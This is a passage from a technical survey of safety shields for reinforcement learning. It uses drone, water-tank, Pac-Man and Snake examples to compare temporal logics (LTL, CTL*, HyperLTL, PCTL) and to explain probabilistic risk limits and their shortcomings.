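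Under this assumption, the drone arrives with probability one in still air. Suppose the target is never more than *n* moves away and the drone has four actions. At each step it makes the right move with probability at least ε/4, so it reaches the target within the next *n* moves with probability at least *q* = (ε/4)ⁿ. The chance that *k* such attempts all fail is at most (1 − *q*)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as *k* grows. The path on which the drone circles forever still exists, so the shielded model does not satisfy F *target*, because LTL requires the formula to hold on all paths.

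The calculation gives only a very weak bound on when the drone arrives. With ε = 0.1 and *n* = 10, *q* is about 10⁻¹⁶. At one move per second, the bound allows an average wait of three billion years for an agent that has firmly learned to circle. The guarantee no longer holds if the designers switch off the random moves after training.

A better assumption concerns the drone's battery rather than the agent's habits. Suppose every action, including hovering, uses one unit of charge, and the drone cannot recharge on the way. It has 20 units left and the target is 8 moves away. A shield that keeps the target within reach lets the drone hover for 12 steps. After that, the charge equals the distance, and the shield allows only moves along a shortest route. The drone now arrives on every path, whatever the agent prefers. Because every step uses charge, the battery gives F *target* a deadline, which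 makes it a safety property. If the drone can land on a roof and wait there without using charge, there is no deadline, and the agent can again put off its arrival forever.

### Shields that push toward the goal

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that enforces liveness without a deadline. It is a post-shield for policies that give each action a probability. Before the flight, an algorithm identifies the model's unsafe actions, the actions the agent may take only finitely often, and groups of actions that make progress. If the agent keeps returning to places where it could take an action from one of these groups, it must keep taking actions from that group. The algorithm needs to know which moves are possible but not how probable they are.

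During the flight, the shield counts how often the drone has passed up a chance to make progress. It adds γ times this count to the probability of the neglected action, where the operator chooses γ, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. It then removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ.

Suppose that at one corner of the block the agent turns toward the target with probability 0.1 and starts another lap with probability 0.9. After *n* missed turns, the shielded probability of another lap is 0.9/(1 + γ*n*). With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.1, this falls to the threshold after 80 missed turns, and the drone has to turn. With γ = 1, it has to turn after 8.

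Anand and colleagues prove that, with this shield, every path from the winning region meets the requirement if the designers treat chance as an adversary, and that the requirement is met with probability one if they leave chance random. Instead of minimum interference, they prove a weaker property. For flights of any given length, the designers can choose γ and θ small enough that every opening stretch that could still lead to success stays almost as likely as it was without the shield. Smaller values make the drone arrive later. F *target* does not specify how to balance interference against delay, so someone has to decide how urgent arrival is. The values can change in flight, for example if the battery runs low and the drone has to reach a charging station soon.

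### Goals that stay achievable when the world changes

A shield that keeps a goal within reach relies on a model that may turn out to be wrong. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) let the shield revise its own specification when that happens. They use a class of LTL formulas called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". Such a formula has the form "assumptions → guarantees", where the assumptions describe the environment and the guarantees describe the agent. Each side can contain initial conditions, rules of the form G(…) that relate one step to the next, and goals of the form G F(…), which must come true again and again. An algorithm can compute a controller for such a formula in polynomial time, whereas full LTL can take doubly exponential time.

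The shield allows any action that obeys the step rules and keeps the agent in the region from which it can still meet all its goals. It does not make the agent pursue those goals. Georgescu and colleagues write that liveness remains achievable but is "strictly not enforced".

While the agent runs, a checker compares events with the assumptions. If it finds a violation, it pauses the agent and starts a repair. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. A second program then tests whether the agent can still meet its guarantees. If the agent cannot, the second program produces a strategy the environment could use to make it violate them. The first program uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees too. The repair produces a new shield and a readable list of the changes.

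One test case is a mine pump that must run after the water gets high and stay off after methane appears, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two rules contradict each other, so the repaired specification requires pumping only when there is no methane. The agents trained for 200,000 steps in a mine where the assumption held and then moved to one where it did not. In the table, "success" is the share of runs that satisfied the repaired rules, and a reward closer to zero is better.

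| Controller | Success in training | Success after the change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |
| Learning agent without a shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | −672 |
| Learning agent with a fixed shield for both rules | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 |
| Learning agent with a repairing shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |

The repairing shield reduced the agent's reward only slightly compared with the fixed shield. After the change, it replaced 19% of the agent's actions, while the fixed shield replaced 40%. However, both rules behind the success figures are safety properties, so those figures are not evidence about liveness.

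Georgescu and colleagues add a liveness goal that high water must always clear eventually. No controller can guarantee this, since methane might stay forever and keep the pump off. They therefore assume that two methane-free steps in a row occur infinitely often. This assumption is also a liveness property, so no finite observation can refute it. If no such window appears for a long time, the checker can only issue a warning.

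The other test case is the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. The specification assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test it starts using two once its oxygen has fallen to 48 out of 64. In the repair printed in the paper, the shield keeps the oxygen rule and drops the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels. With the repair, the submarine never ran out of oxygen. Without it, under the fixed shield, the submarine nearly always did. Again, the success rate covers only the oxygen rule. The shield preserves only the goals that are still possible after the repair, so a delivery drone with such a shield might respond to a storm by cancelling the delivery.

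### Why LTL cannot express "the drone can return"

The second requirement is that the drone can get back to base from wherever it goes. Two LTL formulas resemble this requirement. F *base* requires the drone to be at base at some point, and G F *base* requires it to keep coming back. Both are about what the drone does, so a drone that hovers over a field forever violates G F *base* even if it could have flown home at any moment.

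No other LTL formula works either. Suppose a model has two states, *base* and *out*, and the drone starts at *base*. In system *S*, it can stay where it is or move to the other state at every step. System *T* is the same except that the drone cannot move from *out* to *base*, perhaps because the headwind is too strong. The drone can therefore always return in *S*, but not in *T* once it has left.

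Suppose some LTL formula φ is true of exactly those systems in which the drone can always return. Then *S* satisfies φ. Every trace of *T* is also a trace of *S*, so by the background section's result on smaller sets of traces, *T* also satisfies φ. But the drone in *T* cannot return, so no such formula exists. *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* (Emerson and Halpern, 1986) uses a two-state system in the same way to prove that LTL cannot express "it is possible to reach *P*".

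This limit matters for shields because they work by removing moves, which may turn *S* into *T*. If the only way home crosses a no-fly zone, a shield that enforces the zone strands the drone. No LTL formula about the drone's position can rule this out while allowing everything *S* allows.

### Two readings of "not never"

Leslie Lamport drew attention to this gap three years after Pnueli's paper. In a later note on *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'*, he recalls attending a seminar on Pnueli's logic at Stanford around 1978, where people got very confused about "always". If it doesn't always rain, then at some point it stops raining, but a program that doesn't always give the right answer might give a wrong one and may never do so.

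Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, traces the confusion to two views of time. In linear time, only the future that will actually occur counts. If it is false that the drone is never at base, the drone will be there at some time, so "not never" means the same as "sometime". In branching time, all possible futures count. "Sometime" then means that the drone gets to base in every future, and "not never" means only that it gets there in at least one.

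Lamport proved that each of the two logics he defined can express something the other cannot. His linear logic cannot express "not never" in the branching sense, which means that *P* is true at some point in at least one possible future. His branching logic cannot express F G *P*, the requirement that *P* eventually becomes true and stays true.

Emerson and Halpern replied with a language that contains both, called CTL*. It adds two path quantifiers to the operators of LTL: A for "on all paths from here" and E for "on some path from here". An LTL requirement φ on a system becomes A φ, with a single quantifier at the front. In CTL*, quantifiers can also stand inside a formula, and the requirement on the drone becomes

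AG EF *base*

The formula is true if, on every path (A) and at every moment (G), there is some path from that moment on (E) along which the drone is eventually (F) at base. Its truth depends on the computation tree, which consists of all the paths possible from a state, joined where they share a beginning. Even on a path where the drone never reaches base, EF holds at a given moment if another branch from that moment reaches base. The formula is true of *S* and false of *T*.

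### Which kind of time a designer needs

Lamport preferred linear time for concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. A model of such a program allows many orders of events, but only one will occur, and the programmer wants that one to be correct. Lamport also had two technical reasons. First, his linear logic can express a common fairness condition, that no process is ready infinitely often without ever getting its turn, and his branching logic cannot. Second, programmers often prove that *P* eventually happens by showing that *P* cannot stay false forever. This relies on the principle that *P* either happens eventually or never does, which holds on a single path but fails in his branching logic. He accepted branching time for the nondeterministic machines of automata theory, which succeed if any of their possible computations succeeds.

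Emerson and Halpern answered that these technical reasons apply only to the particular branching logic Lamport had chosen. CTL* can express the fairness condition, and the principle holds in it when correctly translated as A(F *P* ∨ G ¬*P*). They agreed that linear time is generally adequate for verifying an existing program, but saw a need for branching time when an algorithm has to construct a program from its specification. Their example is a process that serves a keyboard. It should be able to wait forever if nobody types, and also to receive a character and process it. A linear specification that permits both also permits a degenerate program in which one of the two can never happen, so an algorithm may produce that program.

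Lamport's later *Proving Possibility Properties* (1995) makes the strongest argument against possibility requirements. Lamport argues that it is pointless to prove that a user may press the *q* key and that a *q* may then appear on the screen. In his view, it is enough to prove that no *q* appears unless someone types it, and that a *q* does appear if someone types it. He considers possibility properties useful mainly for checking a model, since a model in which nobody can press the key is a bad one.

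His argument suggests rewriting the drone's requirement with a proposition *recall*, which the environment can make true at any moment. The new requirement is G(*recall* → F *base*), which means that whenever the operator recalls the drone, it eventually returns to base. Because a recall may come at any time, a drone that is sure to satisfy this formula must never fly to a place from which it could not return. If the return has a deadline, the requirement is a safety property, and the method used for the tank can build a shield for it. However, the model, rather than the formula, now has to capture the possibility of return, by allowing a recall at every step.

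The answer to the dispute depends on what the designer wants to know. A drone that delivers its parcel and lands safely has done nothing wrong on its actual path, even if for ten minutes it could not have turned back. Someone checking a finished flight program for crashes can ignore those ten minutes, but a shield designer has to consider them because the shield decides which options the drone keeps. Shield designers use an algorithm to construct a program from a specification, which is the task Emerson and Halpern had in mind.

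### A label for "return assured"

A designer can keep LTL by labelling the states from which the drone can return. No single LTL formula expresses "can return" for every system, but an algorithm can compute which states of any given finite model have this property. The designer marks those states with a new atomic proposition, *return assured*, and requires G *return assured*, which is an ordinary safety formula.

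For a drone, "can return" should mean that the agent can force a return whatever the wind does. The E in AG EF *base* is weaker, because it also counts paths on which the wind happens to be favorable. For example, a drone might fly along a straight line in gusts that blow away from the base. Each move uses one unit of charge. In calm air, a move covers two cells toward base or one cell outward, and a gust reverses these distances. The drone can wait and recharge at base.

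The algorithm starts with the base and repeatedly adds every state from which some action leads into the set whatever the wind does. First it adds the states one cell away with at least one unit of charge, then those two cells away with at least two units, and so on. When it finishes, *return assured* holds exactly where the charge is at least as large as the distance. An outward move can take the drone two cells further away and always uses one unit, so the shield allows it only if the charge exceeds the distance by at least three. Four cells from base, the drone may fly further out with 7 units of charge but not with 6.

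When the drone is six cells from base with 4 units left, EF *base* is true because three moves in calm air would bring it home. But the drone cannot guarantee its return, because steady gusts would strand it two cells short. A shield built on EF *base* would let the agent enter states like this one, where getting home depends on the weather.

The new label is consistent with the proof above, which compared *S* and *T* under the same labels. The state *out* now has the label *return assured* in *S* but not in *T*, so the traces of *T* are no longer traces of *S*. The label therefore has to be computed again whenever a move is removed, whether by the designer or by the shield itself. If another rule closes the only route home, a label computed before that rule took effect is wrong. The designer should first remove the states and actions that the other safety rules forbid and then compute the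 label on what remains. If the drone can wait safely at base, one pass is enough, since a drone that follows its route home keeps the label at every step.

Some robots do not need the label. Anand and colleagues note that work in robotics commonly assumes that a robot can reach its goals from every safe position, because most robots can retrace their path. A drone with a limited battery and a tailwind cannot rely on being able to retrace its path.

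Alternating-time temporal logic can express the whole requirement directly with its strategy operator, here ⟨⟨drone⟩⟩, if the wind counts as one of the other players. CTL*'s two quantifiers are the extreme cases. E corresponds to a strategy that all players carry out together, and A to what happens even if no player cooperates. In this notation, *return assured* is ⟨⟨drone⟩⟩ F *base*, and the shield's task is to maintain

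⟨⟨drone⟩⟩ G ⟨⟨drone⟩⟩ F *base*

The drone has a strategy for staying forever in places from which it has a strategy for getting home. It may never carry out the inner strategy, the one for getting home. A designer who uses the label *return assured* computes the inner part first and writes only the outer G in LTL. A reader of G *return assured* therefore has to consult the model to find out what the label means.

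### Requirements that compare two flights

Suppose a program assigns drones to orders, and a city requires it to treat all neighbourhoods equally. Two orders that differ only in the customer's neighbourhood must then arrive equally fast. Or suppose nobody watching the drones may find out which parcels contain medicine. Both requirements compare one possible run of the program with another.

LTL cannot express equal treatment. The proof adds traces rather than removing them, because if all of a program's runs treat people equally, any subset of those runs does too. Suppose a program has a single run, in which a customer on the north side places an order and the drone delivers it at step 2. A second program also has a single run, in which a customer on the south side places the same order and the drone delivers it at step 9. Each program satisfies equal treatment because it has no second run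 to compare. An LTL formula for equal treatment would therefore be true of both traces, and so also of a third program that can produce either run. But in the third program, the south side waits seven steps longer.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements "hyperproperties" in 2008, according to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025). A hyperproperty is a property of a set of traces.

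CTL* does not help, even though it has path quantifiers. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) explains why with the formula AA φ. Each A quantifies over paths, but φ refers only to the path from the second A, so it cannot relate the two. *The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics* (2020) describes relating several paths as a second dimension of temporal logic, independent of the choice between linear and branching time.

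Clarkson and colleagues extend LTL to a logic called HyperLTL, which gives each path a name and attaches that name to the propositions. If *same order* means that two runs have the same inputs apart from the neighbourhood, equal treatment becomes

∀π ∀π′. *same order*(π, π′) → G(*delivery*_π ↔ *delivery*_π′)

For any two runs π and π′ with the same order, a delivery takes place in one exactly when it takes place in the other. The paper expresses a form of secrecy in the same way, by requiring any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. Other forms of secrecy need "there is" as well as "for all". One requires that for every run there is another that looks the same from outside but has a dummy value in place of the secret. This requirement can fail when a designer removes runs, as can the secrecy of the bit *x* in the background section.

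A technique similar to the *return assured* label lets LTL express equal treatment. A designer can combine two copies of the system into one, so that a single path contains a run of each copy and an LTL formula can compare the two runs. Only one of the two deliveries takes place, so a shield would have to simulate the other. Clarkson and colleagues doubt that this method extends to requirements that mix "for all" and "there is".

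HyperLTL has limits too. *The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics* discusses promptness, the requirement that a single bound on the number of steps hold for all runs, and uses a stronger logic to express it. For the drone, promptness means that there is some number of steps within which every flight arrives. F *target* on all paths requires every flight to arrive but sets no common bound, and a designer who writes a deadline in LTL must choose the number in advance.

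## Pac-Man and a drone in the wind: limits on the probability of harm

A city that licenses delivery drones might require only that the chance of a crash on any flight be at most 10%. LTL cannot express this requirement, and neither can CTL* or HyperLTL. Shield designers instead use LTL to describe acceptable flights and set the probability limit outside the formula.

### Two days with the same flights

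Suppose a drone tries to cross the gap between two towers in one step. It either lands on the far side or crashes, and then it stays where it is forever. On a calm day it crashes with probability 0.05, and on a windy day with probability 0.5. The same two traces are possible on both days. In one, *crash* is true from step 1 onwards, and in the other it is never true.

No LTL formula holds in exactly those systems whose crash probability is at most 0.1. Such a formula would hold on the calm day. Systems with the same traces satisfy the same formulas, as explained in the background section, so it would also hold on the windy day, when the drone crashes half the time. The same argument works for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, using two processes with the same traces, one with a risk below the limit and one with a risk above it.

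CTL* and HyperLTL cannot express a limit on the probability of harm, for the same reason. The truth of a CTL* formula depends only on the computation tree, and the truth of a HyperLTL formula depends only on the set of traces. The two days have the same states and the same possible moves, so they have the same tree and the same traces, and every formula in either logic has the same truth value on both days.

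LTL can limit the probability of a crash to zero. Any crash happens after finitely many steps, and every finite sequence of possible moves has some positive probability. G ¬*crash* therefore holds on all paths exactly when the probability of a crash is zero. For a safety property, a designer using LTL can only rule out all risk or leave it unlimited.

### One in a billion counts as much as nine in ten

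The shield for the water tank has this limitation too, because a safety game contains no probabilities. In Könighofer and colleagues' drone game, the environment can move a drone heading north from cell 3A to 3B or, with a gust, to 4B. The game is the same whether the gust has a probability of 90% or one in a billion, so the shield blocks the same actions.

This is reasonable to accept when a designer has too little data to estimate the probabilities, or when the environment may contain an opponent whose behavior follows no fixed probabilities. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a learning agent flies a drone to a target while a second drone may do anything, including trying to ram it. The agent with an absolute shield never violated the safety rule in training. It also converged in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed to reach a similar reward, because avoiding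 the other drone was the hard part of the task.

Pranger and Könighofer ran a similar test with an opponent that only followed a fixed patrol route, but they still computed the shield for the worst case. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never found an effective way to avoid capture. In both tests the agent had a safe way past any opponent on the grid, so assuming the worst case did little to hinder it.

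Often no shield can guarantee safety. Sensors and motors rarely fail, but in a game the environment can make them fail every time. The winning region may then be empty, as it would be for a tank whose inflow could fail. Leaving failures out of the model would be too optimistic. For such cases, Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend giving each failure a probability and having the shield keep the probability of reaching a bad state low.

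### A probability operator around the formula

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson described in 1994, can express limits of this kind. Its main operator is P*ⱼ*(φ). As Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, explains, φ constrains the paths and *J* sets a threshold on their probability. The city's requirement becomes

P≤0.1 (F *crash*)

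This is true of the calm day and false of the windy day. The whole formula is still either true or false, as in LTL.

Katoen calls the operator the probabilistic counterpart of the path quantifiers E and A, but they don't match exactly. In the background section's example, the wind diverts the drone half the time. P=1 (F *off course*) is then true, but AF *off course* is false because there is a single path on which the gust never comes.

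PCTL formulas can also contain one probability operator inside another. For example,

P≥0.99 (G P≥0.9 (F *base*))

requires that, with probability at least 0.99, the drone always be somewhere from which it gets home with probability at least 0.9. PCTL allows only one temporal operator directly inside each P. Its extension PCTL* allows any LTL formula there, just as CTL* does after A and E. A designer who has already written the tank's rules as an LTL formula φ can keep them and write P≥0.99 (φ).

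In an MDP, the probability of a crash also depends on the policy, so the designer has to decide which policies the limit covers. If it covers all of them, even the most reckless policy can crash at most 10% of the time. Shield designers usually calculate the minimum probability instead, which is the probability of a crash if the agent does everything it can to avoid one after the current action. This corresponds to the test for the tank, where an action was acceptable if the agent still had a safe strategy afterwards.

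### Calculating the smallest risk

Let *x*(*s*, *h*) be the smallest probability, over all policies, of reaching a bad state from state *s* within *h* steps. Like the winning region, it comes from a backward calculation:

- *x*(*s*, *h*) = 1 if *s* is a bad state.
- *x*(*s*, 0) = 0 if *s* is not a bad state.
- Otherwise, *x*(*s*, *h*) = minₐ Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *x*(*s*′, *h* − 1), where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′.

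P(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′. The sum is the risk of action *a*, and the minimum is the risk of the safest action. The calculation time grows linearly with the number of states, actions and steps.

Suppose a building occupies cells 5A, 5B and 5C of the drone's grid, and there are no buildings from row D upwards. The drone flies only north or east. Each move goes as planned with probability 0.9, and otherwise the southwest wind carries the drone diagonally to the northeast.

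From 4C, flying north has no risk because 4D and 5D are both open. From 4B, flying north leads to 4C with probability 0.9 and into the building at 5C with probability 0.1, so the risk is 0.1. From 4A, flying north leads to 4B with probability 0.9 and into the building with probability 0.1, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. From 3A, flying north usually leads to 3B, where the drone can continue north without risk. With probability 0.1 it leads to 4B, where the risk is 0.1. The risk from 3A is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, because a crash requires two gusts in a row.

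The table gives the risks for *h* = 3. A longer horizon does not change them.

| Cell | Risk of north | Risk of east | Moves an absolute shield allows | Moves with a risk of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3C | 0 | 0 | both | both |
| 4C | 0 | 0.9 | north | north |
| 3B | 0 | 0.09 | north | north |
| 3A | 0.01 | 0.181 | none | north |
| 4B | 0.1 | 1 | none | none |
| 4A | 0.19 | 1 | none | none |

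Könighofer and colleagues define a probabilistic shield by a limit ε and call an action safe if its risk is at most ε. With ε = 0.05, the drone may fly north from 3A. An absolute shield allows no action there, although 99 out of 100 drones that fly north can avoid the building. The limit applies to the risk of each action. The next section discusses whether it also keeps the total risk of a flight under a limit.

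The figures assume that the drone makes the best possible decisions after the current one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) also consider assuming the worst possible decisions. In the grid, flying north from 3A would then have a risk of about 99%, because a pilot who turned east at every later step would almost certainly hit the building. Jansen and colleagues warn that a shield using this measure can leave the agent with no permitted action.

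### How far ahead to calculate

Suppose a drone's motor fails with probability 0.001 at every step, whatever the drone does. The risk of failure within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and within 10,000 steps it exceeds 99.99%. Over an infinite horizon, the risk is 100% for every action, so a shield with any risk limit below 100% would have to block them all.

For this reason, shield designers often use a finite horizon of *h* steps. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting *h* to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in a learned model accumulate over a longer horizon, and that a shorter one leaves fewer states to examine.

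If the horizon is too short, the calculation misses dangers that are a few moves away. With *h* = 1, the risk of flying east from 3A is 0, because neither 4A nor 4B contains a building. The risk is 0.1 with *h* = 2 and 0.181 with *h* = 3. A shield with a one-step horizon would let the drone fly to 4A, where even the best route out has a risk of 0.19.

Looking further ahead usually requires a complete model. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) try to do without one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*. Their shield assesses options, which are courses of action lasting several steps. A learned component uses single-step safety signals to estimate the probability that a whole option will finish safely. In navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer than a single-step shield did, with equal task performance. However, unlike the recursion, which gives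 the exact risk in its model, a learned estimate can be wrong.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

In 4A and 4B no action meets the limit of 0.05, so a shield with a fixed limit needs an extra rule for such cells. Jansen and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available. They write val(α) for the minimum probability of harm after action α, and optval for the lowest such value in the current state. For a number δ between 0 and 1, their δ-shield allows α when

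δ · val(α) ≤ optval

With δ = 1, the agent may take only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.1, an action may have up to ten times the risk of the safest one. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available and the minimum risks stay unchanged. The designers can therefore compute the shield for each state separately.

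Using a ratio causes problems both when the safest action has no risk and when its risk is high. From 3B the drone can fly north without risk, so optval is 0. For every δ above 0, the shield then blocks every action that has any risk, whether one in a billion or 90%. In such states it is as strict as an absolute shield. In 4A, the safest move has a risk of 0.19. With δ = 0.1, the shield allows the drone to fly straight into the building, since 0.1 × 1 is less than 0.19.

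Operators can change δ while the agent runs, because the shield stores the risks in a table. Jansen and colleagues suggest allowing only the safest actions in particularly critical situations, which would solve the problem in 4A. When the agent stops making progress, they lower δ until it moves on, then restore the old value. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative in which the shield uses a fixed limit on risk and allows the safest action if none meets the limit.

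### Ghosts and forklifts

Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They first counted how often each ghost took a given turn in small mazes, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was. They then used these frequencies as the ghosts' probabilities in the model.

The dots affect the score but not whether a ghost catches Pac-Man, so the designers left them out of the model. In one maze, this cut the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹². The designers then calculated the risks over a horizon of 10 steps, separately for each state and each ghost, and combined the results for the ghosts.

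The player earned 10 points for each dot and lost 1 for each step. Collecting all the dots earned 500 points, and being caught lost 500. Either one ended the game. The table gives averages over the training phase of 300 games.

| Maze and ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 10 minutes | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
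| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 18 minutes | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 61 minutes | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 5.5 hours | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts it did not keep Pac-Man safe for a whole game. Jansen and colleagues explain that a horizon of ten steps is too short to prevent the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. In the largest maze, the shield only postponed capture. Pac-Man scored about 340 there even after losing 500 points at the end of the game, so it must have collected at least 84 dots first, compared with at least 37 without the shield.

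In their other test, Jansen and colleagues simulated a warehouse where a forklift collects packages and takes them to the exit. Some corridors are too narrow for two forklifts to pass. They applied the shield only at the crossings closest to the exit, where traffic was heaviest. Without a shield, the average score was −186 and 16% of runs succeeded. With two shielded crossings, the score rose to −27.6 and the success rate to 31%. With eight, they rose to 420 and 71%. Shielding more crossings made little further difference.

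The learning agents in both tests were simple. The Pac-Man agent used only three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. A more capable agent might have learned to avoid some of the ghosts without a shield, so the gap between shielded and unshielded play may be smaller for stronger learners.

### Calculating during play, and removing the shield

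Much of the long computing time goes into positions that may never occur. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues instead calculate the risks while the agent is running. They used a two-player version of the game Snake, in which the snakes choose a direction only at crossings. While the agent's snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each choice the snake will have at the next crossing. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, no calculation took more than a second.

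With a 15-step horizon, a simple learning agent lost no training games to collisions. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield, while an agent without a shield won 54. The method needs time between decisions. If the snake could turn at every step, there would be almost no time to calculate, and there would be too many states to examine.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues also tested what agents had learned about safety by removing the shield after training. They used a more complex neural-network agent, with rewards that encouraged it to cut off the other snake. Some agents trained with an "informed" shield, which penalized them 100 points for each action it blocked. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each agent won, with a risk limit of 0.01 wherever a shield was used.

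| Training | Won without a shield | Won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield | 776 | 919 |

When tested without a shield, the agent that had trained without one did best. The shield had kept the other agents out of collisions during training, so they had not learned from the heavy penalty for losing. The informed shield only partly made up for this. All three agents did about equally well when tested with a shield, so an operator who trains an agent with a shield should keep using it after training.

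### A drone in a 5% wind

The wind demonstration by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues shows how the limit affects a drone's route. The drone must deliver a package without hitting a building. Each cell has its own wind direction, and the wind has a 5% probability of displacing the drone in that direction. The shields use a horizon of 20 steps and limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The agents trained for about 400,000 steps, with a reward for delivery and penalties for crashes and time.

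The unshielded agent learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap where the risk of hitting a building is relatively high. With ε = 0, the agent flew all the way around the building. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them than the unshielded agent did.

A lower limit led to fewer crashes in training, as expected. The agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 also learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with ε = 0. These two limits ruled out the riskiest routes, which left less to explore, but still allowed a fairly direct route. With ε = 0, the shield forbade all risk and forced the drone into a detour that lowered its final reward.

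If a single gust during the next move could drive the drone into a building, that move has a risk of at least 5%. This exceeds the limit of 0.03, so the shield blocks the move whenever a safer one meets the limit. The best limit depends on the map and the wind, and the demonstration covers only one map.

### When the probabilities are estimates

A probabilistic shield is only as reliable as its probabilities. In the grid with the building at 5A to 5C, flying north from 3A has a 1% risk if the probability of a gust is 10%. If the true probability is 30%, the risk is 9%, and a shield with a 5% limit should have blocked the move.

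*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore replaces each estimated probability with an interval and calculates the risk for the worst values in the intervals. If the data give an interval of 0.05 to 0.2 for the probability of a gust, the worst-case risk of flying north from 3A is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is within the limit. With less data, the interval might extend to 0.3, and the shield would block the move even if the true probability were 0.1. If the interval ran from 0 to 1, the environment could choose every outcome freely, as in the game for the water tank.

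When no action meets the limit, the method allows the action whose risk is closest to it, along with actions of similar risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues likewise guard against every probability in a learned range. The range contains the true values with a chosen level of confidence, so their guarantee that the LTL formula holds with the required probability has the same confidence level.

More data can narrow the intervals. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities while the agent explores and compute the shield from the current estimate. The designers then have to decide when to recompute the shield and how to balance safety against exploration. For example, a drone that never flies near a building gathers no data about the wind there.

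### Tools for building these shields

Tempest is a program that computes shields for probabilistic environments, and Pranger and Könighofer know of no other available tool that does so. It builds on Storm, the program that Jansen and colleagues used for Pac-Man. Their Python library, tempestpy, saves users from connecting Tempest's output to their learning software by hand. The user supplies a model of the environment, a limit such as 0.05 and a query such as

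`Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]`

This query returns the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. As in PCTL, the temporal formula is inside the brackets and the probability operator is outside. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and compares the results with the limit.

The user also has to write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. Pranger and Könighofer provide MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds that needs no such function and generates its models automatically. In one of them, the agent has to cross slippery tiles next to lava and slips with probability 0.1. With limits of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training.

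For other environments, writing the model can still take considerable effort and expertise. Tempest also represents every state individually, so it can handle only small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add methods that represent many states together.

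## A five-state example: why a shield that sees one path cannot enforce a probability exactly

The probabilistic shields described so far limit the risk of each action, but the city's rule for delivery drones limits the risk of a whole flight. A shield can therefore keep every action within its limit and still let the flight exceed the city's limit.

### Four gaps at ten percent each

Könighofer and colleagues use a chain of four decisions to show why a shield that sees one path cannot enforce a probability exactly. Suppose a drone has to pass four buildings in a row. At each one, it can take a safe detour or fly through a narrow gap, where it crashes with probability 0.1. The probability of a crash over the whole flight must not exceed 0.1. A flight through one gap meets this limit, but a flight through two exceeds it, with a crash probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

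At every building, a shield that evaluates each action by its best possible future calculates a 10% risk for the gap, because the drone can go the long way round afterwards. The shield therefore allows all four gaps, and a drone that takes them all crashes with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

Könighofer and colleagues consider three rules for the second building. One is to always allow the gap, as above. This rule needs no memory and leaves the agent plenty of options, but it doesn't keep the flight within the limit. They still choose it for their probabilistic shields and acknowledge the drawback.

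A shield could instead allow the second gap only if the drone had gone round the first building, which would keep every flight within the limit. Permissive policies take this approach. Könighofer and colleagues object that such policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict an agent because of risks it has already survived. But the city's limit covers all flights from take-off, including those that ended in the first gap, so the risk a drone has already survived still counts. If 1,000 drones set out to fly through both gaps, about 190 crash.

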